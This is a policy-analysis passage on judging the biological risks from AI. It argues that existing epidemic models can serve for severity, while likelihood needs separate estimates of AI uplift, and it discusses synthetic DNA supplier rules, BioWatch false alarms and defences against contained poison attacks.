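Vaccines, treatments and disease surveillance help against an epidemic whatever its origin, as the National Academies committee emphasised. An article in War on the Rocks by a researcher in AI and bioengineering calls the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses the "cornerstone" of defence against biological risks from AI, with only a few additions specific to AI. Some experts at the federation's meeting likewise favoured "no-regret" preparations, which would help against many kinds of threat. A government might reasonably ask why it needs a separate assessment of AI if the defences are mostly the same.

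AI-assisted biological misuse largely doesn't need its own framework for assessing severity. An assessor can adapt the models that public health agencies already use for natural epidemics to account for how a deliberate release might differ. This saves work and makes the estimate easier to review.

Likelihood has to be assessed differently, because a model of natural influenza does not show whether a company's chatbot makes an attack more likely or whether a government should regulate the sale of synthetic DNA. The White House policy of 5 November 2026 requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic genetic material only from certified suppliers that check customers and orders. The Congressional Research Service notes that these duties fall on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on the developers of AI models. Judging whether they are enough requires an estimate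 of how much the models add to the likelihood of an attack.

Better preparation also reduces the harm that AI could do. If new vaccines halved the deaths in any epidemic, the AI model in the example would add 250 expected deaths a year instead of 500. Even then, the epidemic would be more than 60 times as serious as the contained attack. Preparations also do not always work as intended. BioWatch, an American system meant to detect biological attacks on cities early, often raised false alarms because of naturally occurring microbes, which undermined trust in it and complicated the response.

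Pandemic defences do much less against contained attacks. Isolating patients, for example, does not limit the harm from a poison. A government prepared only for pandemics would still need antidotes, decontamination teams and hospitals able to treat many poisoned people on the same day.
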